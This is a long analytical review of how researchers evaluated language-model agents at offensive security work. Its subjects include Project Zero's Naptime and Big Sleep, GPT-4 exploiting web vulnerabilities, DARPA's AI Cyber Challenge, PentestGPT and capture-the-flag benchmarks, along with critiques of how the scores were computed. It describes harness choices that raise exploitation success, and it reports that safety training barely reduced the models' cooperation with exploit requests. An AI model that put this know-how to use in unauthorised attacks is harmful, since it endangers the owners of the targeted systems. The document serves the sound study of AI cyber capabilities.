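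The smaller models also struggled partly because the prompt didn't fully explain the task. Meta's prompt never mentioned that the program had a memory flaw, and Glazunov and Brand at first left this out too. When they added a sentence telling the model to find and exploit a vulnerability, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with twenty attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72. They expected a similar improvement from GPT-3.5 Turbo but give no result for it. GPT-4 Turbo had apparently inferred the task without the added sentence. Testing Flash with the original prompt would have understated its ability, even with every tool in place.

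### Twenty attempts without tools

Repeated attempts alone raised scores much less than tools did. Without tools, GPT-4 Turbo's score on the buffer overflow tests rose from 0.02 with one attempt to 0.12 with ten and 0.20 with twenty. With Naptime's tools, it scored 0.71 in a single attempt.

Even this modest rise is poor evidence of skill, because a model got half marks for any answer whose length fell within a particular four-byte range. The GPT models varied their answers more than the Gemini models, so they hit the range more often by luck. With twenty attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 0.19, almost the same as GPT-4 Turbo, while Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 0.02. Glazunov and Brand expected these scores to level off at around 0.50, since no model was getting full marks.

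The same figures provide a check on the pass@k formula. If every success earned half a mark, a score of 0.02 means that GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in about 4% of single attempts. Assuming that every program was equally hard for it, the expected scores for ten and twenty attempts are

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-0.96^{10}\right)\approx 0.17 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-0.96^{20}\right)\approx 0.28$$

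The observed scores, 0.12 and 0.20, are clearly lower. Rounding explains only part of the difference. The 0.02 could have been rounded up from as little as 0.015, but even 0.015 would lead to 0.13 and 0.23.

The programs most likely varied in difficulty. Suppose GPT-4 Turbo found the right length 8% of the time on half of the programs and never on the other half. Its average success rate would be 4%, but extra attempts would help only on the first half.

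| Attempts | Expected, all programs equally hard | Expected, half of them hopeless | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The split into halves is invented, and other mixtures would fit about as well. But the direction of the error is general, as Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove. If θ is the model's success rate on a particular task and s is the average of θ over all tasks, then for n attempts

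$$\text{average pass@}n \;=\; \mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-\theta)^n\right] \;\le\; 1-(1-s)^n$$

With more than one attempt, the two sides are equal only if the model has the same success rate on every task. The more the rates differ, the larger the shortfall. Bay and Yearick re-analysed published results and found almost no dependence between attempts at the same problem, which leaves differences in difficulty as the main cause of the shortfall.

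GPT-3.5 Turbo did not fall short of its predicted scores. Based on its score of 0.01 with one attempt, the predictions were 0.09 and 0.17, and it scored 0.10 and 0.19, a small excess that rounding can explain. Perhaps its answers varied in length in much the same way for every program, which would make all the programs about equally hard for it.

By contrast, Gemini 1.5 Pro with tools scored 0.40 on one attempt and 0.96 on ten. If it had a 40% chance of solving each program on each attempt, the formula would predict about 0.99 for ten attempts. A model that could solve only 40% of the programs would have stayed at 0.40. Gemini 1.5 Pro could evidently solve nearly all of them, but not reliably, so its single-attempt score badly understated what it could do.

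### The easy crash behind the 0.76

In the advanced memory tests, the model only had to make the program crash. Glazunov and Brand report a rise from 0.24 to 0.76 in their introduction, but this comparison overstates the effect of the tools in several ways.

The scores of 0.24 and 0.76 come from different models. The 0.24 was the best score by any model in Meta's tests. GPT-4 Turbo, which had scored 0.16 in those tests, scored 0.76 with twenty attempts.

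Glazunov and Brand had also made crashes easier to detect. Since an overflow doesn't always cause a crash, they compiled the programs with AddressSanitizer, which stops a program as soon as it misuses memory. This change alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.16 to 0.32 with one attempt and no tools. Allowing twenty attempts raised it to 0.42. Naptime accounted for only the remaining rise, from 0.42 to 0.76.

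Some of the crashes had nothing to do with the flaws Meta planted. Many programs passed the model's input to a small function that deliberately stopped the program if it met an unexpected character, so a model could pass the test by triggering this check. Glazunov and Brand noticed the problem when they reviewed their results, removed the check and ran everything again. All scores in the table come from tests that used AddressSanitizer.

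| Model | No tools, one attempt | No tools, twenty | Naptime, one attempt | Naptime, twenty | Naptime, twenty, before the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

GPT-4 Turbo lost more than a quarter of its score. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost almost nothing and became the best model, at 0.58. The corrected figures are in the same post as the original ones, but the 0.76 is in the introduction, and people have kept repeating it. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), for example, cites a rise from 24% to 76% without mentioning the correction.

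After the correction, tools made little difference to a single attempt. With tools, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.26 to 0.32, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse. This may be because a longer procedure gives a model more chances to make a mistake.

The benefit of tools appeared over repeated attempts. Without tools, three of the four models reached 0.32 after ten attempts and did not improve after twenty. It seems that models could crash about a third of the programs with inputs they had never tested, and that further guessing did not help with the rest. With tools, all four models kept improving between ten and twenty attempts.

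The models could probably have scored higher still, because Glazunov and Brand did not search carefully for the best settings. On the uncorrected tests, forty attempts raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 0.60 to 0.68. With 32 steps per attempt instead of 16, it reached 0.76 in only twenty attempts, apparently also on the uncorrected tests.

Meta largely accepted the criticism. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), which describes the next version of the test suite, says that Meta's exploit tests used a single prompt and that Naptime had shown how tools and a harness could improve the results.

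### Which changes mattered

Naptime combined several improvements, so its results can't show which helped most. Turtayev and colleagues came closer to an answer by using 85 tasks from InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking puzzles for high-school students.

The first tests used a basic harness that allowed ten actions per attempt. GPT-4o solved 26 of the puzzles (30%) with one attempt and 43 (50%) with ten. GPT-4 solved 40 (47%) with one attempt and 53 (62%) with ten. If GPT-4o had had a 30% chance of solving every puzzle on each attempt, ten attempts would have solved about 97% of them. Most of its failures in the basic harness were therefore on puzzles it was unlikely to solve in any attempt, and more attempts of the same kind would have been a slow way to solve them.

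A better harness let GPT-4o solve most of the puzzles it had failed with the basic one. Turtayev and colleagues installed more hacking software, showed the model its full history, had it write down a thought before each action, and allowed up to 30 actions. With OpenAI's o1-preview writing a plan partway through, GPT-4o solved 81 puzzles (95%) within five attempts. When GPT-4o wrote the plan itself, it solved 79, compared with 43 in ten attempts with the basic harness.

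They then changed one part of the best setup at a time.

| Change | Puzzles solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No plan | 78 |
| No extra software | 78 |
| Ten seconds per command instead of five minutes | 78 |
| Ten actions instead of 30 | 77 |
| No enforced format for the model's commands | 73 |
| GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o | 71 |

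No single part of the harness was essential. Removing the enforced format, which only ensures that the computer can read the model's commands, hurt results the most. Without it, the model solved eight fewer puzzles, nearly as large a drop as from switching to a much smaller model. The US and UK AI safety institutes had a similar problem with o1. According to NIST, it had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so the institutes adapted their agents to it.

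Turtayev and colleagues attribute their results mainly to the written thoughts, but every setup in the table includes them, so the comparison does not test that claim.

Some of the 95% may also come from memorised flags. InterCode-CTF uses published puzzles, and the agent sometimes submitted flags that belonged to other puzzles. When the researchers told it to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, although seven of those puzzles were easy enough to solve in a step or two, so it might have solved them. The researchers suspect that the training data included part of the benchmark. This makes the 95% a doubtful measure of skill. But memorised flags would have been just as useful in the basic harness, so they don't easily explain the rise from 43 to 79.

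*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found the same general pattern with Qwen2.5-Coder, an openly available model from late 2024. On three sets of capture-the-flag tasks, the model's scores rose as the number of attempts increased from 1 to 10 and the number of actions from 10 to 30. Each increase helped less than the one before. Extra actions were often wasted because the agent got stuck repeating the same command.

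They recommend that evaluators keep raising both numbers until the score stops improving, and publish evidence that it has. By that standard, few tests from 2024 measured what a model could do.

Real attackers, however, can't always repeat an attempt. Someone with a copy of a program can run it as often as they like, as in all of Meta's tests. But a login page may lock the account after a few failures, and a company's defenders may notice and respond. As Wei and colleagues point out, an attacker in that position gets one try, so the single-attempt score is the one that matters. For GPT-4 Turbo on the corrected memory tests, that score is 0.32 rather than 0.55.

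### Harnesses in 2026

Naptime's effect looks unusually large compared with later measurements. *ShellBench* (2026) tested 18 models in each of five harnesses on everyday computer tasks. The gap between a model's best and worst harness was typically 8.3 points, while the gap between the best and worst models in the same harness was typically 47.9. Among the five best models, the two gaps were about equal, at 9.6 points between harnesses and 7.9 between models.

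This is consistent with the Naptime results. *ShellBench* compared working harnesses with one another, whereas Glazunov and Brand compared a harness with a single reply made without tools. Giving a model decent tools can make a very large difference, even if swapping them for another decent set makes a much smaller one.

Even a difference of about ten points can mislead. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a programming benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own. Someone who saw only the two scores might think they came from different generations of model.

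It's less clear whether strong or weak models gain more from a good harness. In Naptime's buffer-overflow tests, GPT-4 Turbo gained by far the most, but *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites another benchmark on which the choice of harness affected weaker models more. Both could be true if weak models benefit from a harness that simplifies the task and struggle in one that gives them more to manage. Glazunov and Brand thought a simpler version of Naptime would probably help smaller models, but they kept the more flexible one because they expected real work to require it.

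Some evaluators no longer try to separate a model's performance from that of its harness. *CWE-bench* (2026), a security benchmark, runs each model in a named coding harness, states that the scores reflect both, and reports results for one attempt and for four. It also counts an attempt as a failure if the model's safety filter refuses the task, so the scores reflect refusals as well as ability.

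### Small puzzles and real programs

Glazunov and Brand concluded only that models with the right tools could do "admittedly rather basic" vulnerability research. In a large real system, a researcher has to find the right place to look and work out how much of the system an attacker could influence.

They compared solving these puzzles to a much narrower job. Human experts reviewing a large program sometimes pick out one suspicious part and set up a fuzzer to test it. Naptime was doing something like the fuzzer's work, after someone else had chosen the target. That is useful, but existing automated tools could already do it.

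The results don't show how far the models were from handling larger programs or carrying out complete attacks. A 100-line program fits easily into a model's context window, so the models hardly needed the code browser, which Project Zero had built for large projects. The tests also didn't require a complete attack. A model could pass the advanced memory tests by crashing the program, and the buffer-overflow tests by changing a number.

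Glazunov and Brand called for harder, more realistic benchmarks, and later ones have moved in that direction. ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in the part of the Chromium browser that runs JavaScript, with the browser's usual defences switched on. Models earn credit in stages, from reaching the vulnerable code to running code of the attacker's choice. Project Zero applied Naptime to real software before the end of 2024, under the name Big Sleep.

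## Exploiting flaws in real software

In April 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign moved from small test programs to real software. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a web browser, a command line and web search, and had it attack software with known flaws. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) when given their CVE descriptions, but only one (7%) without them. How much the 87% rate reflects GPT-4's own ability depends on how much information the descriptions supplied.

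### Fifteen known flaws

Fang and colleagues took 14 flaws from the CVE catalogue and one from an academic paper. They used only open-source software and left out any flaw they couldn't reproduce, which probably favoured flaws that are easy to exploit. Most were in web applications, such as WordPress plug-ins, and none involved memory corruption. Eight were rated high or critical in severity, and 11 became public after GPT-4's training cutoff.

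The 87% is the share of flaws that GPT-4 exploited at least once in five attempts (pass@5). Only 40% of individual attempts succeeded. If all 15 flaws had been equally hard, that rate would predict 92% for five attempts, close to the actual result. So with a description, GPT-4 could exploit nearly every flaw in the sample, but not reliably. It failed every attempt on two flaws, one because the agent couldn't operate a website's menus, and the other possibly because the detailed description was in Chinese, which may have confused it.

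GPT-3.5 and eight openly available models exploited none of the flaws. Two widely used security tools, ZAP and Metasploit, also exploited none, though Fang and colleagues couldn't run them on several of the targets. They suggested that GPT-4 might have an "emergent capability", meaning one that appears suddenly as models improve, but said this needed more investigation. They didn't test any Claude or Gemini models, so the results don't show that GPT-4 was unique.

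Without the descriptions, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of them. It tended to pick one type of attack and keep trying variations of it. With descriptions, it had failed on only two of the 15 flaws, so it must have exploited at least two of the four it identified but failed to exploit without them. The descriptions therefore seem to have helped, directly or indirectly, with exploiting flaws as well as finding them.

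### Were the exploits a search away?

The security researcher Chris Rohlf thought that GPT-4 had probably looked up existing exploits. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), he reported finding public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them only a few lines long. The official database entry for each flaw linked to the exploit, and the agent could search the web. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 only the description of one flaw, it failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contain. He concluded that GPT-4 was a capable automation tool that combined existing pieces, and that the study did not show it could write new exploits.

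Outsiders couldn't check this because Fang and colleagues published no prompts, code or model outputs. They said OpenAI had asked them not to publish the prompts, but they offered to share them on request. Rohlf doubted publication would have put anyone at risk.

Rohlf showed that the agent could have found the exploits, but not that it used them. His list of the flaws, which the security site CTFIoT reprinted, includes one with no public exploit, in a program called Peering Manager. GPT-4 exploited that flaw too. GPT-3.5 had the same search tool but exploited none of the flaws. Even a known exploit can take work to carry out. One successful attack on a WordPress site took 100 actions, 70 of which were spent navigating the site.

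GPT-4 could evidently carry out many known attacks on unpatched web applications. That is useful to a criminal, who can also search the web. But the study is weak evidence that GPT-4 could work out an exploit from a description alone. The researchers could have tested this by running the agent again with the descriptions but without web search.

### Attacks without a description

The same group then studied the harder case, in which the agent doesn't know the flaw beforehand. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) used 14 web flaws made public after GPT-4's training cutoff. They checked by hand that the agents did not look the flaws up.

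The system used a team of agents instead of one. A planning agent explored the website and decided what to try. A manager agent then chose among six others, most of which specialised in one type of attack or one tool. When one failed, the manager could run it again with better instructions or call another.

The team exploited 42% of the flaws within five attempts, and 18% of individual attempts succeeded. Teams built on Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen 2.5 72B, two large openly available models, exploited none. Llama refused 31% of the time.

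The table compares these results with those of the first study and of *CVE-Bench*, a later test by Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025). All scores are for five attempts. The study of teams gives the single agent's results only as ratios, which imply that it exploited about 11 of 14 flaws with a description and 3 of 14 without.

| Test | With a description | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, one GPT-4 agent, 15 flaws | 87% | 7% |
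| Zhu and colleagues, one GPT-4 agent, 14 flaws | about 79% | about 21% |
| Zhu and colleagues, team of GPT-4 agents, 14 flaws | not tested | 42% |
| *CVE-Bench*, best GPT-4o agent, 40 flaws | 25% | 13% |

The drop from 87% to 7% is the most extreme in the table. On the second set of flaws, the single agent's success rate with a description was less than four times its rate without one, and the team closed part of that gap. GPT-4 depended heavily on being told what the flaw was, but some of that dependence came from a harness that was poor at exploring. It's unclear whether the researchers also kept the single agent from searching when it had a description, so the 79% can't be used to rebut Rohlf's objection.

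Much of the team's success came from how the researchers organised it. They chose the specialisms, gave each specialist five or six documents to consult, and supplied details such as a user account. Without the documents, the success rate for single attempts fell by about half. When the researchers removed the planner and manager and called the specialists at random, the rate fell to a thirteenth of its original level.

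The agents probably could not have exploited some of the flaws even with more attempts. If all the flaws had been equally hard, an 18% success rate per attempt would have meant a 63% success rate over five attempts, but the actual rate was 42%. In one case, the vulnerable page was not mentioned anywhere on the site, and the agents never found it.

Critics also questioned the term "zero-day". *AutoPentest* (2025) objects to its use for these flaws, which were already in the CVE catalogue. (It also gives the result from the first version of the study, 53% on 15 flaws.) Similarly, the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities* (2024) that the models "aren't finding new vulnerabilities".

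I think the criticism of the term is right, but the result still has some value, because an agent that doesn't know about a flaw has to find it even if other people already know. The larger difference from real research is that someone had already confirmed that each site had a flaw that people could find and exploit.

*CVE-Bench* was a broader test, with 40 critical web flaws published over six weeks in 2024. Its figures are uncertain. The results section gives 25% with a description of the flaw and 13% without, but the introduction gives 13% as the best score with a description. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists the original results as 12.5% and 10%, and notes that a later audit found problems with the scoring. All of these figures are far below the 87% for the first 15 flaws, which suggests that those flaws were unusually easy.

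One of the three harnesses in *CVE-Bench* did better without descriptions of the flaws. In one case, the agent had a description of a flaw but found and exploited an easier one in the login form. A description can apparently distract an agent from an easier way in. The team of agents owed many of its successes to sqlmap, an existing program that automatically finds and exploits database flaws. About two thirds of the team's successes without a description involved access to a database.

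Models have since become much better at exploiting known flaws. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview built eight working exploits on its own from 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser.

### Five teaching labs with the names changed

Another way to test for recall is to disguise a familiar problem. In *Good News for Script Kiddies?*, Jin, Fu and Li (2025) used five exercises from SEED Labs, a public collection for teaching software security. Most of the flaws involved memory or the timing of operations. The researchers removed the explanatory comments and made a second version of each program with meaningless names for its variables and functions.

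The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three small open models. GPT-4o also read each attempt and wrote a better request for the next one, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then counted the mistakes that kept the final exploit from working.

Safety training did little to stop the OpenAI models from cooperating. GPT-4o cooperated in 97% of its responses and GPT-4o mini in 96%, about the same as Dolphin Phi (95%) and Dolphin Mistral (93%), two models without such restrictions. Llama 3 cooperated in only 27%, so its poor results partly reflect refusals.

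No model produced a working exploit for any renamed program, though GPT-4o's attempts usually had only one or two mistakes. On the original programs, some models may have succeeded at two of the five labs. Dolphin Mistral did best on the originals and much worse on the renamed versions, which led Jin and colleagues to suspect that its training data included the labs.

Recall is a plausible explanation, but descriptive names also make code easier to understand. A model can infer more about a variable's purpose from "buffer_size" than from "var3". Jin and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, and five exercises are too few to separate them. A better test would replace the names with different but equally meaningful ones.

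Two differences help explain why GPT-4o failed at classroom exercises when GPT-4 had exploited real software. GPT-4 could act on a live website and see the result, while the lab models got only written advice from another model. In one lab, every attempt got the same memory distance wrong, though a debugger could have shown the correct value. The labs also required low-level exploits, whereas most of the real flaws were in web applications.

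### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested automated systems on much larger programs in its AI Cyber Challenge. The competition was meant for defence, but the systems had to find flaws before repairing them. For the semi-final in August 2024, the organisers planted flaws in versions of five real projects: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite, and two Java programs, Jenkins and Apache Tika.

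DARPA (2024) reported that nearly 40 systems together found 22 planted flaws and repaired 15. A slide from DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives the number of challenges as 59, so the systems found 37% and repaired 25%. These totals count a flaw if any system found it, so most individual systems probably found far fewer than 22.

The number of repairs may understate what the systems could do. In *SoK*, a study of the whole competition, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain that a system had to prove a flaw existed before it could get credit for repairing it. This disadvantaged systems that were good at repair but poor at discovery, and the organisers changed the rule for the final.

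The systems also used fuzzers and other program analysis, so the results don't measure the abilities of language models alone. According to *SoK*, all seven finalists of August 2025 ran several fuzzers in parallel. Five also had language models write inputs to trigger suspected flaws. The other two relied on fuzzing for this and used models in supporting roles, such as suggesting starting inputs. Trail of Bits, which came second, avoided the most powerful reasoning models and used ordinary software for any step that didn't need a model.

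In the final, the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Better models may have contributed to the rise in the detection rate from 37%, but the teams also had another year, larger budgets and different challenges.

In the semi-final, Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, found and repaired a bug in SQLite that nobody had planted and that could crash the program. A team member told Georgia Tech that Atlantis did this without human intervention, and that the team hadn't expected SQLite to be a target. People had, however, guided the search in advance by writing their own code-review habits into the prompts. In *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3*, Team Atlanta describes a mixture of language models and conventional analysis but doesn't identify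 which part found the bug. The team also concedes that human researchers might consider the bug trivial.

### Testing the models on Nginx

Ristea and Mavroudis, of the Alan Turing Institute, used the semi-final's version of Nginx to test language models without the fuzzers. They published the test in October 2024 as the *AI Cyber Risk Benchmark* and later renamed it *HonestCyberEval*. The test covers 14 planted flaws, which DARPA released too recently for the 2024 models to have seen in training.

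The researchers did most of the work of finding the flaw. They gave the model the file or files containing it, the code of the test program and the type of memory error to cause, and they repaired all the other planted flaws. The model had to write an input that caused the error. If it failed, it received the result, criticised its attempt and tried again.

In the second version of the paper, which covers six models from 2024, o1-preview succeeded on 11 of the 14 flaws. The other five models (GPT-4o, o1-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) succeeded on two or three each. The paper gives o1-preview's score as 64.71%, or 11 out of 17. The correct figure is 79%, because the flaws are numbered up to 17 but three numbers are missing.

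Later versions divide by 14 and include newer models. They allow up to 15 attempts, in three rounds of five, and let most models submit their inputs through a tool, which avoided problems with reading their answers. The same 2024 models mostly did better:

| Model | Flaws triggered in the later version, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 6 |
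| GPT-4o, both versions tested | 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4 |
| o1-mini | 1 |

The October version of Claude more than doubled its score, so the first test had understated its ability. But o1-preview was far ahead under both sets of rules, which is good evidence that it was better at this task. The full version of o1 scored only nine. It had also done worse than o1-preview on some of OpenAI's hacking puzzles.

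### Big Sleep and SQLite

Team Atlanta's bug in SQLite prompted Google to look for a more serious one. In November 2024, Google Project Zero (2024) announced that Big Sleep, the successor to Naptime, had found a previously unknown memory-safety vulnerability in SQLite using Gemini 1.5 Pro. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day Google reported it, before it reached an official release.

People narrowed the search considerably. The team collected recent changes to SQLite and removed the trivial ones by hand. They then gave the agent a change and its description, and asked it to look for related problems the developers might have missed. They chose this task because it suited the models of the time better than an open-ended search. The copy of SQLite also had extra internal checks switched on, and one of them stopped the program when the flaw occurred.

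The agent did the rest of the investigation itself. It read the relevant code, formed a theory and wrote a test. When the test failed because a component was missing, it worked out why and switched to another component. The flaw it eventually triggered was only loosely related to the change it had started from. Its theory was vague until the program crashed, but it then explained the cause accurately. It did not build an exploit, and it was the human researchers who judged the flaw likely to be exploitable.

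Google called this the first public example, as far as it knew, of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software. There may be an earlier case, though it is debatable whether it involved an "agent". In August 2024, the programmer Alfredo Ortega wrote on an Openwall mailing list that he had found a memory flaw in the operating system OpenBSD almost six months earlier, using a simple tool and the model Mistral Medium.

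Google didn't give a success rate in its announcement, or say how many changes it had tried, how many runs had failed or how many false leads people had to check. One success shows that a 2024 model could make a real discovery with this much help, but it doesn't show how often that would happen.

The discovery is also only limited evidence that Big Sleep outperforms fuzzing. SQLite's regular fuzzing had missed the flaw, but one of the setups left out the component that contained it and another used an older version of the code. Google then ran a setup without these problems for 150 hours of processor time and still didn't find the flaw. However, the team acknowledged that the fuzzer, AFL, was poorly suited to languages like SQL, in which most random inputs are invalid. It thought a fuzzer designed for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep at finding vulnerabilities.

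## Carrying an attack through many steps

Big Sleep had to find one flaw and trigger it. To take over a server, an attacker has to learn which services it runs, find a weak one, get in, and then turn an ordinary account into full control, a stage called privilege escalation. Each stage depends on what the earlier ones turned up. An attacker who overlooks a service at the start may have nothing to attack later, and one who finds a password has to remember where it might work.

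The attacker also doesn't know in advance which steps are needed. A written solution may list ten, but the person who found it probably tried many others that didn't help.

### Ten steps at 90% each

If an agent completes each step of an attack 90% of the time, and any mistake ends the attack, it gets through ten steps only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. Mistakes are rarely that final, though. A mistyped command usually produces an error message, and the agent can try again. If an agent completes a step with probability p and repairs a share r of its failures, its chance of getting through n steps is

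$$\bigl(p+(1-p)\,r\bigr)^n$$

| Share of failed steps repaired | Success over 10 steps | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 12% |
| Half | 60% | 36% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 82% |

An agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time has a 35% chance of completing ten steps. If it can retry each failed step once, with the same 90% chance of success, its chance of completing all ten rises to 90%. Running the whole attack from scratch up to five times, without retrying individual steps, would give it an 88% chance but take far more work.

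But to repair a failure, an agent has to notice it, remember what it has already tried and do something different. An agent that keeps sending the same failing command has an r close to zero, no matter how many actions it takes. Some mistakes produce no error message. If the agent misreads a list of services, for example, it will base its next steps on that mistake. Other mistakes can't be undone, such as a failed login that locks the account. Two models with the same skill at single steps can therefore perform very differently over a whole attack.

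### Taking over practice machines

A penetration test is an attack that a system's owner has authorised to find its weaknesses. *PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 13 practice machines, divided into 182 sub-tasks, from Hack The Box and VulnHub, two sites where people learn this work. The models couldn't run commands, so a professional tester typed in exactly what they suggested and reported the results back.

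The researchers then built a harness, also called PentestGPT, that splits the work between three separate conversations with the model. The first keeps a tree of finished and remaining tasks and picks the next one, the second turns that task into commands, and the third shortens the tools' output.

| Setup | Easy machines taken over (of 7) | Medium (of 4) | Hard (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
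| Bard (Google) alone | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 alone | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 in PentestGPT | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 in PentestGPT | 6 | 2 | 0 |

GPT-4 alone finished four of the seven easy machines, which had 11 sub-tasks each on average. If all sub-tasks were equally hard, it must have completed each with a probability of about 95%, counting any mistakes it repaired. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (Isozaki, Shrestha and colleagues, 2024) notes that Deng and colleagues stopped scoring a machine at the first failed sub-task. Under that rule, a model with 95% reliability should complete about 75% of the sub-tasks, and GPT-4 completed 71%. Seven machines are too few to estimate its reliability precisely, but a model can evidently get 95% of steps right and still fail on nearly half of its targets.

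The models failed most often because they lost context, meaning that they no longer had or used an earlier result. Deng and colleagues counted this 74 times in 195 failed trials, followed by wrong commands (55) and getting stuck (45). The counts for all causes add up to 285, so some trials must have had several. Failing to write a working exploit was the second most common cause for GPT-4 but the least common for Bard, perhaps because GPT-4 reached that stage more often.

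Models also focused too much on whatever they had found most recently. They would try everything they could on one service, while experienced testers survey all the services before choosing one. On one machine, two services were harmless separately but gave a way in when combined. GPT-4 found the weakness in the first but never connected it with the second. In the PentestGPT harness, the model alternated between the two services and made the connection.

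How much the human operators contributed is disputed. Isozaki and colleagues watched a demonstration video in which the operator worked out unaided that a firewall was blocking a tool, chose which output to show the model, and turned a published exploit into a script. They conclude that human intelligence played at least some part in PentestGPT's success. The demonstration was separate from the benchmark, for which Deng and colleagues describe strict rules against operators helping the model.

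Isozaki and colleagues then ran their own test with tighter written rules. They used the PentestGPT harness to run GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on 152 tasks across 13 VulnHub machines. When a model failed a task five times, the testers told it the answer and moved on, so they could score every task.

Llama completed 65 tasks (43%) and GPT-4o completed 52 (34%). Neither model took full control of any machine without failing a task along the way. Even on the easy machines, GPT-4o completed only 38% of the tasks, compared with 71% for GPT-4 in the earlier study. The two studies used different machines, and Deng and colleagues did not score the tasks that came after a failure, which are often the hardest. Still, such a large gap makes it more likely that the operators in the earlier study helped GPT-4.

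Llama's lead is surprising because the model forgot more than GPT-4o did, including the address of the machine it was attacking. Isozaki and colleagues suspect that forgetting made Llama quicker to abandon approaches that weren't working. GPT-4o stuck with one approach even after the testers had told it five times that the approach wasn't working. Llama's advice was also vaguer, so the testers had to ask more follow-up questions, which may have helped it. Part of the gap could also be due to chance, since there was only one run per machine.

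*LLMs as Hackers* (Happe and colleagues, October 2023) tested only privilege escalation on Linux machines, with no human in the loop. Isozaki and colleagues describe its results as good but add that the models lacked common sense, failing to use passwords they had found and repeating commands. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe and Cito, 2025) describes the same study as showing that small models were inadequate, that models had trouble with complex multi-step attacks, and that high-level guidance mattered a great deal.

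### Capture-the-flag competitions

Solving a capture-the-flag puzzle takes fewer steps than compromising a whole machine, and evaluators can run the puzzles without a human operator. Evaluators in this period mainly used three sets. Two came from competitions that the UK AI Safety Institute rated as high-school and university level, and the third was meant for professionals.

The high-school set is InterCode-CTF, which *InterCode* (2023) introduced. It contains 100 puzzles from the picoCTF competition, and its makers took an average of three and a half minutes to solve each one. In March 2024, Google DeepMind published an evaluation of its models for dangerous capabilities, and Turtayev and colleagues report that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of the 81 puzzles it attempted. According to Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), the larger models could solve various entry-level challenges, but all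 the models struggled with challenges that needed longer exploration and planning.

*NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) draws 200 puzzles from seven years of New York University's competition. The researchers gave five models a command line, a tool for reading compiled programs and five attempts at each puzzle. The published scores are percentages by category, which work out to 10 puzzles solved by GPT-4 and eight each by GPT-3.5 and Claude 3. Mixtral and Llama 3, two openly available models, solved none.

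The models look better than this when compared with human teams, but the comparison is unreliable. Claude 3 scored 1,500 points in the 2022 final, above the median team's 1,321. A single puzzle can be worth 500 points, so three lucky solutions would be enough to reach that score. In the same final, GPT-3.5 scored 1,000 and GPT-4 scored nothing, although GPT-4 is generally more capable. In 2023, Claude 3 scored nothing in either round. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cybench* that the 2023 event came after Claude's training data ended, so the model may have seen solutions to the 2022 puzzles.

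Cybench, the professional set, has 40 puzzles from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024. It adds an objective measure of difficulty, which is the time the first human team took to solve each puzzle. The times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

Eight models each had one attempt at every puzzle. The researchers also ran a guided version, which led the model through a series of questions ending with the flag.

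| Model | Flags found alone | Flags found with guidance | Guiding questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
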